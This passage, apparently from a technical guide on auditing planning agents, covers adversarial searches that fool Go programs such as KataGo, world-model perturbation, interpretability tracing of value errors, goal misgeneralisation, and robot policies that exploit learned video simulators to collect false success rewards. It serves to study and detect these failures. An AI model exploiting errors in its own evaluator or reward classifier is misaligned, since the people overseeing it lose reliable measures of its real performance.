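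For the budget test, the auditor repeats the search from the same saved states with more candidates and measures the plans that win. The basic comparison can use the 10,000 runs already suggested for testing the ends of imagined plans. Testing three larger budgets adds one winning plan per budget for each of the 50 states, which takes 3,000 more runs in total. To find out how much the errors reduce performance in normal use, the auditor also needs runs in which the agent takes only the first action of each plan and then searches again. These runs are slower, so it makes sense to reserve them for the states where another plan did better than the chosen one.

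## Searching for situations that fool the agent

Ordinary test episodes find common errors but usually miss rare ones. Suppose an agent fails in one episode out of 10,000. The probability that 1,000 random episodes contain no failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

If a failure occurs in about one in 10,000 episodes, an auditor who runs 1,000 episodes will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The auditor would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If 1,000 episodes show no failures, the auditor can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about one in 330.

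A failure rate also applies only to the kinds of situation that were sampled. An opponent can seek out a failure that almost never happens by chance, and a planner that selects for overrated plans can steer towards one even without an opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe a weakness in KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. They found it with a directed search, which uses optimisation to choose the test situations. To their knowledge, nobody had exploited it since KataGo's release in 2019.

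### How to run a directed search

1. Choose what the search may vary.
2. Set constraints that keep each case realistic.
3. Maximise the gap between the agent's score and a trusted judgement.
4. Confirm each find in the environment with new runs.

| What varies | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A walking robot's joint angles and speeds | Values within the range seen in the logs, and a pose that is physically possible |
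| Observation | Lighting or floor colour | Changes that leave the right action the same |
| Another agent's actions | An opponent's moves | Legal moves only |
| The agent's own planned actions | Small changes to recorded motor commands | Commands the motors can carry out |

The best trusted judgement is the average real return of the plan the agent scored. In a board game, a much longer search can replace it. An audit for exploitation should look for situations that maximise the agent's score minus the real return, not the absolute difference, because a planner exploits only overestimates.

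The last step needs new runs because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large, as in the comparison with rejected plans. Even if the agent's scores are exactly right in 1,000 situations, a standard error of 2 in each measured return makes the largest gap about 6.5 on average.

### Altered positions in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for positions in which strong Go programs make mistakes that a beginner could recognise. Like MuZero, these programs use a policy network and a value function to guide a tree search. But they search with the real rules of the game, so their world model is exact and any failure has to come from the value function, the policy network or the search procedure.

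The search started from positions in real games and added either one stone or one stone of each colour, without changing whose turn it was. Each added stone had to be meaningless, defined as changing the probability of winning by at most 0.1 compared with passing. It also had to lie in territory one player already controlled.

The trusted judgement came from an examiner, KataGo with 800 simulations per move. Because KataGo was also one of the programs under attack, the examiner could have made the same mistakes. Lan and colleagues therefore made it also evaluate the move it had preferred before the stones were added. If it still misjudged the altered position, its estimate would usually no longer match the one for the original, and the search would discard the case. Shared mistakes are therefore more likely to make the search miss real failures than report false ones.

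In a value attack, the program's estimated probability of winning had to be nearly right in the original position and wrong by at least 0.5 in the altered one. In a policy attack, the program had to switch to a move that lowered its probability of winning by at least 0.5. The old move had to be good in both positions, and the new one had to be bad in both.

Running the examiner on every altered position would have taken too long, since each game offered about 600,000 of them. Let v be the program's estimate, V the examiner's, s the original position and s′ the altered one. A successful value attack requires v(s′) to be at least 0.5 from V(s′), and V(s′) to be at most 0.1 from V(s). Therefore

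|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The examiner has already calculated V(s), so this check needs only one quick call to the program's network. It removed over 99 per cent of the altered positions. An auditor can use the same shortcut for a robot. If floor colour shouldn't affect the return, the auditor measures the return once and runs the simulator again only for colours that noticeably change the agent's score.

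Lan and colleagues attacked the networks of four programs, without tree search, on 99 games. By adding up to two stones, the value attack succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of games and the policy attack on 92 to 97 per cent. They then tested KataGo with tree search, using 50 simulations per move, on 19 games. The value attack still succeeded on 58 per cent and the policy attack on 68 per cent. Because the sample was so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the value attack is wide, from about 34 to 80 per cent. An attack counted as successful if it found a single bad position anywhere in a game, so these figures do not show how often the programs err.

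Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of cases, and agreed about the rest after thinking longer. They recognised all the bad moves made by the networks without tree search, but only 70 per cent of those made with it. For the other 30 per cent, the only evidence is the examiner's judgement.

Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. The network also receives the recent moves, and the altered record implies that KataGo itself chose to play a pointless stone. Someone who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found.

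### An opponent that steers the agent into failure

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only the opponent's moves. They trained a second Go program, the attacker, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights and could only make legal moves.

When KataGo played without tree search, Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat it in 99.9 per cent of games by inducing it to pass too early. Lan and colleagues replied that this relied on a scoring rule that people rarely use that way. Wang and colleagues then blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But a new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness that did not depend on the scoring rule.

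The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is roughly one simulation. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. It generally plays poorly, and human amateurs beat it.

KataGo's value function was badly wrong in these games. It typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, so the attack does not depend on one precise sequence of moves.

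### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later version playing with 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against that version playing with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against KataGo. They then built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network was the cause of the weakness.

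| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
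| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same research. Some of the rates, including those at 100,000 and 10 million visits, are based on only 40 or 50 games.

All the attacks in the table use some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness: KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. That attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits.

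Each defence worked against the attackers that KataGo had trained on but failed against newly trained ones. The defences did make attacks harder, and some attacks worked only when KataGo searched little. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that the type of network was not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does.

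### Search as protection against a wrong value function

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it was still vulnerable at ten million visits per move. At that setting, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

A search can correct a wrong value only if it goes deep enough to reveal the mistake. If there are three plausible moves at every turn, a search of 4,096 positions can cover every line of play to a depth of seven or eight moves, and a search of ten million can cover every line to a depth of 14 or 15. Multiplying the budget by more than 2,400 only about doubles the depth. KataGo's search goes deeper along promising lines, but it relies on its policy network to identify them. In one of the positions that Lan and colleagues found, KataGo had not discovered the right move after 50 simulations because the network gave that move too low a probability.

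Search can also hide errors in the value function during ordinary play, so good results don't show that the value function is accurate. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on Tic-Tac-Toe, a game small enough to compare the value function with the true result in every legal position. The agent played optimally, but its value function sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a winning position or a win in a losing one. The errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited during training.

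Deeper search protects agents with a learned world model less than it protects KataGo, because their predictions become less accurate further ahead. Considering more candidate plans in TD-MPC2 does not extend the search beyond three steps, so it cannot correct an overestimate that becomes visible only after that.

### Perturbing a world model

The Go attacks leave the world model untested because it is exact. Agrawal and colleagues search for errors in a learned world model, and use what they find to train it. They take a recorded transition from latent state z to z′ under action a, then look for small changes, δ_z and δ_a, that maximise

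‖ f̂(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′ ‖²

where f̂ is the world model. No number in the latent state may change by more than ε_z, and no number in the action by more than ε_a. The search begins with a random change and calculates, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. It then moves every number in that direction by 1.25 times the limit and cuts off anything beyond the limit. With a limit of 0.02, an initial change of 0.005 would grow to 0.03, which the limit reduces to 0.02. The world model then trains on the altered inputs, with z′ still as the target. More elaborate searches with two or three steps gave no consistent benefit.

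The purpose is to help gradient-based planners. Agrawal and colleagues offer two explanations for why these planners end up where the model is wrong. First, many small improvements to the actions can lead the model into latent states it never saw in training. Second, ordinary training penalises wrong predictions but not misleading gradients, and can leave many false optima where the planner gets stuck.

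To address the first explanation directly, they executed the planner's action sequences in the simulator and retrained the model on the real outcomes. The table, from a revised version of their paper, compares this with adversarial training by success rate over 50 trajectories per task. The last column is for the sampling-based cross-entropy method.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on executed plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
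|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Two rooms with a door | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Two-link arm | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

After adversarial training, the gradient planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Adversarial training also narrowed the gap between predicted and real outcomes, while training on executed plans did not. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that misleading slopes matter more than missing data. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, which used more trajectories on the block and maze tasks. Adversarial training still did better on the two-room task, where both methods used all 1,920 trajectories, though it went through them twice.

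An auditor can't use this search unchanged, because the target z′ is the result of the original action. Part of the measured error may come from the model correctly predicting that the altered action has a different result. The auditor should instead execute the altered actions in the simulator and compare the model's predictions with the resulting states. Comparing this error with the error after random changes of the same size shows whether the model is especially inaccurate in the directions a gradient planner can find. Changes to the latent state are harder to check, since the altered state may not correspond to any real situation.

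### Whether the agent would ever get there

A developer may object that the agent would never reach the situation the search found. When an attacker wins by legal moves, as in the KataGo games, the game record answers the objection. For an altered starting state, the auditor has to estimate how often the agent would get there by itself. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established test:

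1. Describe the failure as a region, such as "leaning more than 20 degrees while the score exceeds the real return by at least 10", because the agent will almost never hit exactly the same state twice.
2. Find ordinary episodes that come near this region, and save the simulator at those moments. Measure nearness in physical quantities, since distance in latent space can mislead.
3. Run the agent from the saved moments with its own planner and new random seeds.
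4. Multiply the share of ordinary episodes that come near the region by the share of runs that then enter it.

Suppose 5 per cent of ordinary episodes come near the region, and 8 of 400 runs started from there enter it. The estimated rate of entry is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one episode in 1,000. If the 5 per cent is exact, the 95 per cent range is roughly one in 2,300 to one in 500. Observing eight such failures would take about 8,000 ordinary episodes. If none of the 400 runs enters the region, the rate by this route is probably below one in 2,600. The agent may also reach the region by routes that the saved moments do not cover.

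If no ordinary episode comes near the region, the auditor can define a wider region around it and work inwards in stages, multiplying the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. The runs must use the planner, because the nominal policy may avoid a state that the planner steers towards for its high score.

Even if the robot never enters the region, its planner may simulate plans that do, and a hallucinated value there can still change the robot's next action. The auditor should therefore also count how often candidate plans enter the region and check whether excluding those plans changes the chosen action.

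These estimates assume that nobody is trying to cause the failure. KataGo might play for years without encountering the ring attack, but it can lose most of its games against an opponent who knows the attack. An audit should state whether other people or programs can influence the agent's situation. If they can, the audit should treat any failure they could cause as reachable, however rare it is in ordinary use.

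### What a failed search proves

A search that finds nothing shows only that one method failed under particular constraints and with a particular amount of computing power. One attacker trained by Tseng and colleagues stalled at a 4 per cent win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits. An auditor who had tried only that attacker might have called the defence a success. But another attacker won 42 per cent of games against the same version with 16 times as many visits. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did poorly against the version it had trained on. The last attacker beat all three of those versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

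*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, claims that, to the best of FAR.AI's knowledge, no machine learning system for a non-trivial task has ever withstood a well-resourced attack. The claim is broad and unproven, but it is a reason to ask how much effort went into a search that found no way to fool the agent.

A failed search is more informative if the auditor knows what errors the search can find. The auditor can test this by planting an error, for instance by training a copy of the value function to overrate a small set of states, and running the same search on the copy. If the search misses the planted error, its failure on the real agent is only weak evidence that the agent has no such errors. If it finds the planted error, it can detect errors of that size and kind, though perhaps not others. The auditor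 should also repeat the search from different starting points and report how much computing power it used.

Only an exhaustive search can prove that no failure exists, and only within the set it covers. Grupen and colleagues could check every legal position in Tic-Tac-Toe. Lan and colleagues used a quick check that discards only positions that can't meet their criterion. If their value attack finds nothing, that comes close to proving that none of the alterations they allowed to the game produces a qualifying position. It falls short of proof because their shortcut for finding meaningless stones relies on an assumption about the game. An auditor can't check every case for a robot with continuous states and actions, so a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a failure that more searching would find.

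## Tracing an error inside the networks

If the earlier tests have flagged a plan as exploitation, an auditor who has the networks' weights can look for the cause inside them. The auditor first finds the step at which the error enters the score, then finds which features of the latent state raise the score at that step. A feature is any quantity that a network represents in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Finally, the auditor changes the suspected feature and checks whether the plan still ranks first.

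### Finding the step where the error enters

The gap between a plan's imagined score and its score after acting measures the combined effect of the reward and state predictions, but doesn't show which step went wrong. The auditor can find the step by computing intermediate scores. For each k from 0 to H, the simulator executes the plan's first k actions, the encoder turns the resulting observation into a latent state, and the world model imagines the rest. The score S_k combines the k real rewards, the remaining predicted rewards and the value of the final imagined state. S_0 is the imagined score, and S_H is the score after acting.

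Take plan B from the first example, which scored 62.71 with γ = 0.99 because the value function gave 63 for its imagined final state. Suppose the predicted rewards are correct, but the value function gives only 60 for the real final state. The scores might be:

| Real steps before imagining starts | Score | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.71 | |
| 1 | 62.60 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 59.90 | 2.70 |
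| 3 | 59.80 | 0.10 |

Nearly all of the 2.91 error comes from the model's prediction of the second step. A plot of the distance between imagined and encoded latent states could point to the third step instead, because a small early error may grow later. The decomposition suggested here is not a standard test, but it needs only a resettable simulator and the agent's own modules.

If the real return is lower still than the score after acting, the value function also overrates the real final state. The auditor can then run the nominal policy from there and look for sudden jumps in the value estimate. At each step, the surprise is

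δ_t = r_t + γ V(z_(t+1)) − V(z_t)

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, searched for errors with a weighted sum of these surprises, called generalised advantage estimation:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

They set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95, so each later surprise counts about 5 per cent less than the one before. An extreme sum can mean that the value estimate was wrong or that something unlikely happened. An overestimate that neighbouring states share produces hardly any surprise, and the Bellman error has the same weakness.

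Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game where it must dodge enemies and saws to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the value function estimates the discounted probability of finishing the level. At one point the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the agent's own figure for a saw.

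Neither mistake changed what the agent did, because it had no planner and its policy network chose actions without using the value estimate. Such mistakes would be more likely to affect a planner that compares final states by value, since three extra points for a false coin could change which plan it chooses.

### Attributing the value to features

To find which shape had caused the jump, Hilton and colleagues used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. The simplest method multiplies each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. It fails where the output has levelled off. For example, if the value is 10 × min(a, 1) and the activation a is 2, the slope is zero, so the method attributes none of the value to a, although the value would be 0 if a were 0.

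Integrated gradients, the method they chose, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline b to the actual activations a:

attribution of activation j = (a_j − b_j) × average slope with respect to a_j along the line

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average slope is 5 and the attribution is 2 × 5 = 10. The attributions always add up to the difference between the values at a and b.

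Hilton and colleagues used zero as the baseline. For a flagged plan, the encoded real final state is a more useful baseline, because the attributions then divide V(ẑ_H) − V(z_H) among the numbers in the latent state. In plan B, the attributions would add up to 3, and one group of numbers might account for 2.6 of that.

Hundreds of attributions are hard to read, so Hilton and colleagues used a mathematical method to group them into a few features, then looked at the images that activated each feature most. They found features for coins, saws and enemies, mostly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Two researchers judged between 4 and 53 per cent of the features interpretable when the agent had trained on only 100 levels, and between 70 and 96 per cent when it had trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training makes features interpretable, but they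 call the ratings subjective and this explanation highly unproven. If it is right, an agent trained on one narrow robot task may be hard to interpret with this method.

Attribution can also mislead when the features are clear. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. If reaching the end should add 2 points to the value, one network could add 1 for each feature, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks would give the same estimates in training, but an auditor would see the wall raising the value in the first and lowering it in the second.

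Unusual inputs make attribution less reliable. At the step with the false saw, most features had large positive and negative attributions at once, and Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. An exploited error is likely to involve an unusual latent state, so attribution may be least reliable for the errors the auditor most needs to trace.

### What a probe can explain

Attribution identifies the numbers that matter, but not what they represent. Probes, which earlier tested whether a latent state contained enough information, can help the auditor name what changed. For example, the auditor can use a probe to check whether the robot's speed or lean differs between the imagined and real latent states.

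Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models that learned Breakout and Pong from images. IRIS divides each image into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. For each game, Zhang took 10,000 frames, read the true positions and scores from the console's memory, and trained linear and nonlinear probes on every layer. These are the best R² scores for Breakout, with a probe on the raw image as a control:

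| Quantity | Raw image | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Pong, linear probes on both models scored at least 0.97 for the ball. Zhang concludes that the models represent the game in an approximately linear form. The ball results support this, but the results for the paddle and the game score are not evidence about the models, because the control does just as well on them.

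Reporting only the best layer can also hide large differences between linear and nonlinear probes in other layers. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the nonlinear probe scored 0.91. As with the scrambled CartPole state, a linear probe alone would miss the information. But a nonlinear probe can calculate a quantity that the network never calculates, so it needs the same probe on the raw input as a control.

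### A readable quantity need not be a used one

Even a perfect probe shows only that a network contains a piece of information, not that the network uses it. For example, a value function's output may not depend on the robot's speed even though a probe reads the speed accurately. To test whether the network uses a quantity, the auditor has to change that quantity inside the network and see whether the output changes.

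Zhang tried this by shifting IRIS's activations along the linear probe's direction. Larger shifts changed the predicted symbols more, with correlations of about 0.97. A shift along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of the same shift along a ball direction. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses the representations.

That conclusion is too strong. A larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also records how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the way the shift implied. Zhang acknowledges that shifts along a single direction are a coarse test.

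A more demanding experiment comes from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their agent is a recurrent network, one that carries its internal state from step to step, and it has no separate world model. They trained probes to predict its later moves from its activations, then edited the activations to change what the probes read. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights, the smallest edit that raises the reading h·p to at least α is

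h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) × p / ‖p‖²

They counted an edit as successful only if the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

| What the probe reads | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

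The probes decoded the agent's direction and the next box fairly well, but editing either rarely had the intended effect. An auditor who relied on the probes alone would have listed all four quantities as parts of the agent's plan.

A failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the quantity. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations for one square of the board, while those for other squares still described the old plan. Weak edits did nothing, and strong ones could make the agent act randomly. The success rate for box directions rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted an edit as successful if it could send a box in at least one other direction without an obvious dead end.

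### Changing the feature and rescoring the plan

For a flagged plan, the auditor knows the real final state and can use it to choose the target of the edit. Suppose a probe reads a lean of 5 degrees from plan B's imagined final state and 20 degrees from the real one. The auditor changes the imagined state just enough for the probe to read 20 degrees, recomputes the value and compares the plan's new score with those of the competing plans.

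Plan A scored 61.19, so B still wins unless its final value falls by more than about 1.56. If the edit lowers the value from 63 to 60.4, B's score falls to 60.18 and A wins. If the value falls only to 62, B still wins with 61.74, which would mean that the lean contributed to the error but doesn't explain the choice by itself.

The result needs several checks:

- **Random edits.** Changes of the same size in random directions should not remove B from first place equally often.
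- **The reverse edit.** Giving the real final state a lean of 5 degrees should raise its value. If it doesn't, the error may depend on a combination of features.
- **Other plans.** The same correction should have little effect on plans whose imagined lean was already right.
- **Real returns.** Plan A should earn more than B in the simulator, since a change of rank is an improvement only if the new winner is really better.

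As with module swaps, the auditor should also let the planner search again.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed neurons in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. On a physical arm, they compared changing neurons linked to words such as "slow" and "high" with changing randomly chosen neurons, as a control, and with adding the word to the instruction. Without such comparisons, a change in the arm's movement might be one that disturbing any neurons would produce.

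Hilton and colleagues tested their explanation by editing the weights to remove the saw feature from the activations that the next layer receives. When they ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels, its failures at saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while its failures at enemies hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the network used the feature. But when they made the saws invisible to the original agent, it failed at them in 32.20 per cent of levels. The edit produced only about 39 per cent of the increase that invisible saws did, so the network must also detect saws in other ways. An auditor who finds one feature that contributes to an overestimate should expect other features to contribute too.

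### Features that nobody named in advance

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, can find features that the auditor did not think to look for. It is a separate network whose encoder turns a list of activations h into a code z, and whose decoder rebuilds h from z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and a code in which nearly all numbers are zero. Ideally, each number in the code then stands for one recognisable feature, such as contact between a foot and the ground.

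Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, show that an accurate reconstruction of a network's activations can still lose information essential to the task. In one layer of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, their autoencoder reproduced 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations, but replacing the activations with this reconstruction cut the robot's success rate from 68 per cent to zero. In a second model, π0.5, the same replacement left success rates above 95 per cent in every layer tested. Jin and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is more fragile because it picks each action from a fixed set of values, so a small error can change the choice and affect everything that follows.

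An auditor should therefore first replace the latent states with their reconstructions and check that the plans keep their scores and ranks. To edit a feature, Jin and colleagues don't use the reconstruction itself. They change the code from z to z′ and add only the resulting difference:

h′ = h + decoder(z′) − decoder(z)

This method keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. In π0.5, single edits had little effect in the part that processes images and language. In the part that produces actions, nearly every method of selecting features led to edits that made the robot fail. Neither result identifies the cause of a behaviour, because the edits either do too little or disrupt everything.

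The label on a feature also needs testing. A feature that is active whenever the robot is about to fall may contribute nothing to the value estimate. The usual test is steering, which *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) defines as fixing the feature at a large value while the model runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that the effects of steering vary with the input and sometimes go against the intended direction, so steering a feature successfully on one plan is not enough to confirm its label.

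Another approach looks for a circuit, a small part of the network that does a particular job. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) found that as little as 0.16 per cent of a model-based agent's parameters could retain its full performance on tasks that need memory. An editing method that used these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90 per cent of cases on average.

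Sobotka's finding is weaker evidence that the full agent uses these circuits. Sobotka also found that restricting an undertrained agent to such a circuit could improve the agent, and in that case the circuit can't merely describe what the agent was already doing. The study concerns how the agent stores memories and acts on them, not why its value function overrates a state.

### When the value function has learned a different goal

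A value function can respond consistently to something that merely accompanied the reward in training, which produces systematic errors rather than random mistakes about unusual states. This is a form of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike reward misspecification, it can occur even when the reward is correct.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

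Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

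An audit therefore needs to test the actor and the critic separately. Langosco and colleagues note that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function. DreamerV3 also acts through an actor, so a correct critic doesn't rule out this error. TD-MPC2's planner, by contrast, uses the value function directly and would steer towards the wall if that function assigned it a high value.

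A similar split can appear in Dreamer-type agents that train on one task after another. In one set of experiments with three seeds, the world model and value estimates still distinguished good from bad outcomes on old tasks, but the actor no longer chose actions that matched those estimates.

Attribution on ordinary levels would not have exposed the wrong goal. The agent that Hilton and colleagues published shows positive value attribution to the coin in normal play, but it also ignores the coin when the coin is elsewhere. In another agent, the positive attribution mostly disappeared once the coin had moved. The network may have stopped detecting the coin, or it may have detected the coin but given it less weight. Value attribution alone can't distinguish these two cases, so the auditor also has to measure how strongly the coin feature is active.

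A more direct test is to separate things that always occurred together in training. The auditor creates states with both the coin and the wall, only one of them, or neither, and compares the value estimates with real returns. Only the coin should raise the value. For a walking robot, the pair might be moving forward and leaning forward.

More varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere at test time.

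### No complete trace so far

Nobody seems to have taken an error that a planner exploited and traced it to a feature inside the value function. Hilton and colleagues come closest. They identified the image feature behind a false rise in value, but their agent had no planner and the error did not affect its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that a critic had learned the wrong goal, but their agent had no planner either. Later studies of world models and robot policies have used better controls when editing the networks' internals, but have examined predictions, memory or actions instead of value.

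*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that DreamerV3 predicted rewards about 50 times higher than the real ones in a maze where rewards were rare. A collapse in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, predicted the failure 50,000 steps ahead. The collapse may be a useful warning sign, but it does not identify which feature raised the score. A complete trace would start with a plan that reduced the agent's real return, identify the feature that raised the plan's score, and show that correcting this feature leads the planner to a better plan.

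### Planning outside the planner

A policy network can also learn to plan, although the tracing so far has assumed that the agent's planning happens in the component called the planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the same type of Sokoban agent as Taufeeque and colleagues. This agent has no explicit world model or search procedure, only a network with three recurrent layers that run three times before each move. Bush, Chung and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

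Researchers trained probes on the network's representations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes did far better than control probes that saw only the board, so the information came from the agent's own calculations. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths from both ends, and in some cases replaced a short route that would not work with a longer one. Editing the representations steered the agent towards other plans.

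Taufeeque and colleagues agree that the agent has an internal plan. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The plan improved when the network had more time, and showing the network the first position six extra times raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. But they found no sign that the agent holds several complete plans at once and picks the one with the highest value. Bush and colleagues describe the planning as similar to a search from both ends, and believe the agent does evaluate its plans.

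If Taufeeque and colleagues are right, such a network contains no list of scored candidates for an auditor to inspect, so the auditor would have to work out how the network builds its plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) largely did this for a Sokoban agent of this type. This is easier in Sokoban than for a robot, because the Sokoban network's activations are laid out like the board, while a robot's latent state has no such layout.

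These results don't prove that the policy networks in TD-MPC2, MuZero or DreamerV3 plan internally. But Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that policy and value networks may also contain predictive information, which could explain why some agents do well despite poor imagined rollouts. If so, editing the world model would leave some of the agent's predictive information unchanged.

In TD-MPC2, a bad plan may win partly because the policy network proposed it. To check how much this matters for a flagged plan, the auditor can remove the network's candidates and search again, then switch off the planner and see which action the policy network takes alone. If it still chooses the bad action, correcting the score won't be enough, and the auditor has to trace the policy network's choice with the same probes and edits.

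## Repairing the agent and auditing it again

Once an audit has found an error that the agent exploits, the developer can correct the faulty part or change how the agent trains. Many recent repairs come from robotics, where developers train robot policies in learned video simulators. Several groups have reported that the policies exploit the simulators' mistakes.

These policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They first learn to imitate human demonstrations and then improve by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than a physical robot can easily make, so a world model that generates video simulates the robot and its surroundings instead.

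### How a prediction error becomes a false success

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the errors enter training. The policy takes an image and proposes a short series of actions. The world model then generates the next video frames, which the policy uses to choose its next actions. Because the world model builds on its own output, a small early error can grow until the video shows something that could not happen. Another network, the reward classifier, determines from the generated frames whether the robot has completed the task. If the video shows a banana on the plate, the policy receives the reward, even if the real gripper would have missed the banana.

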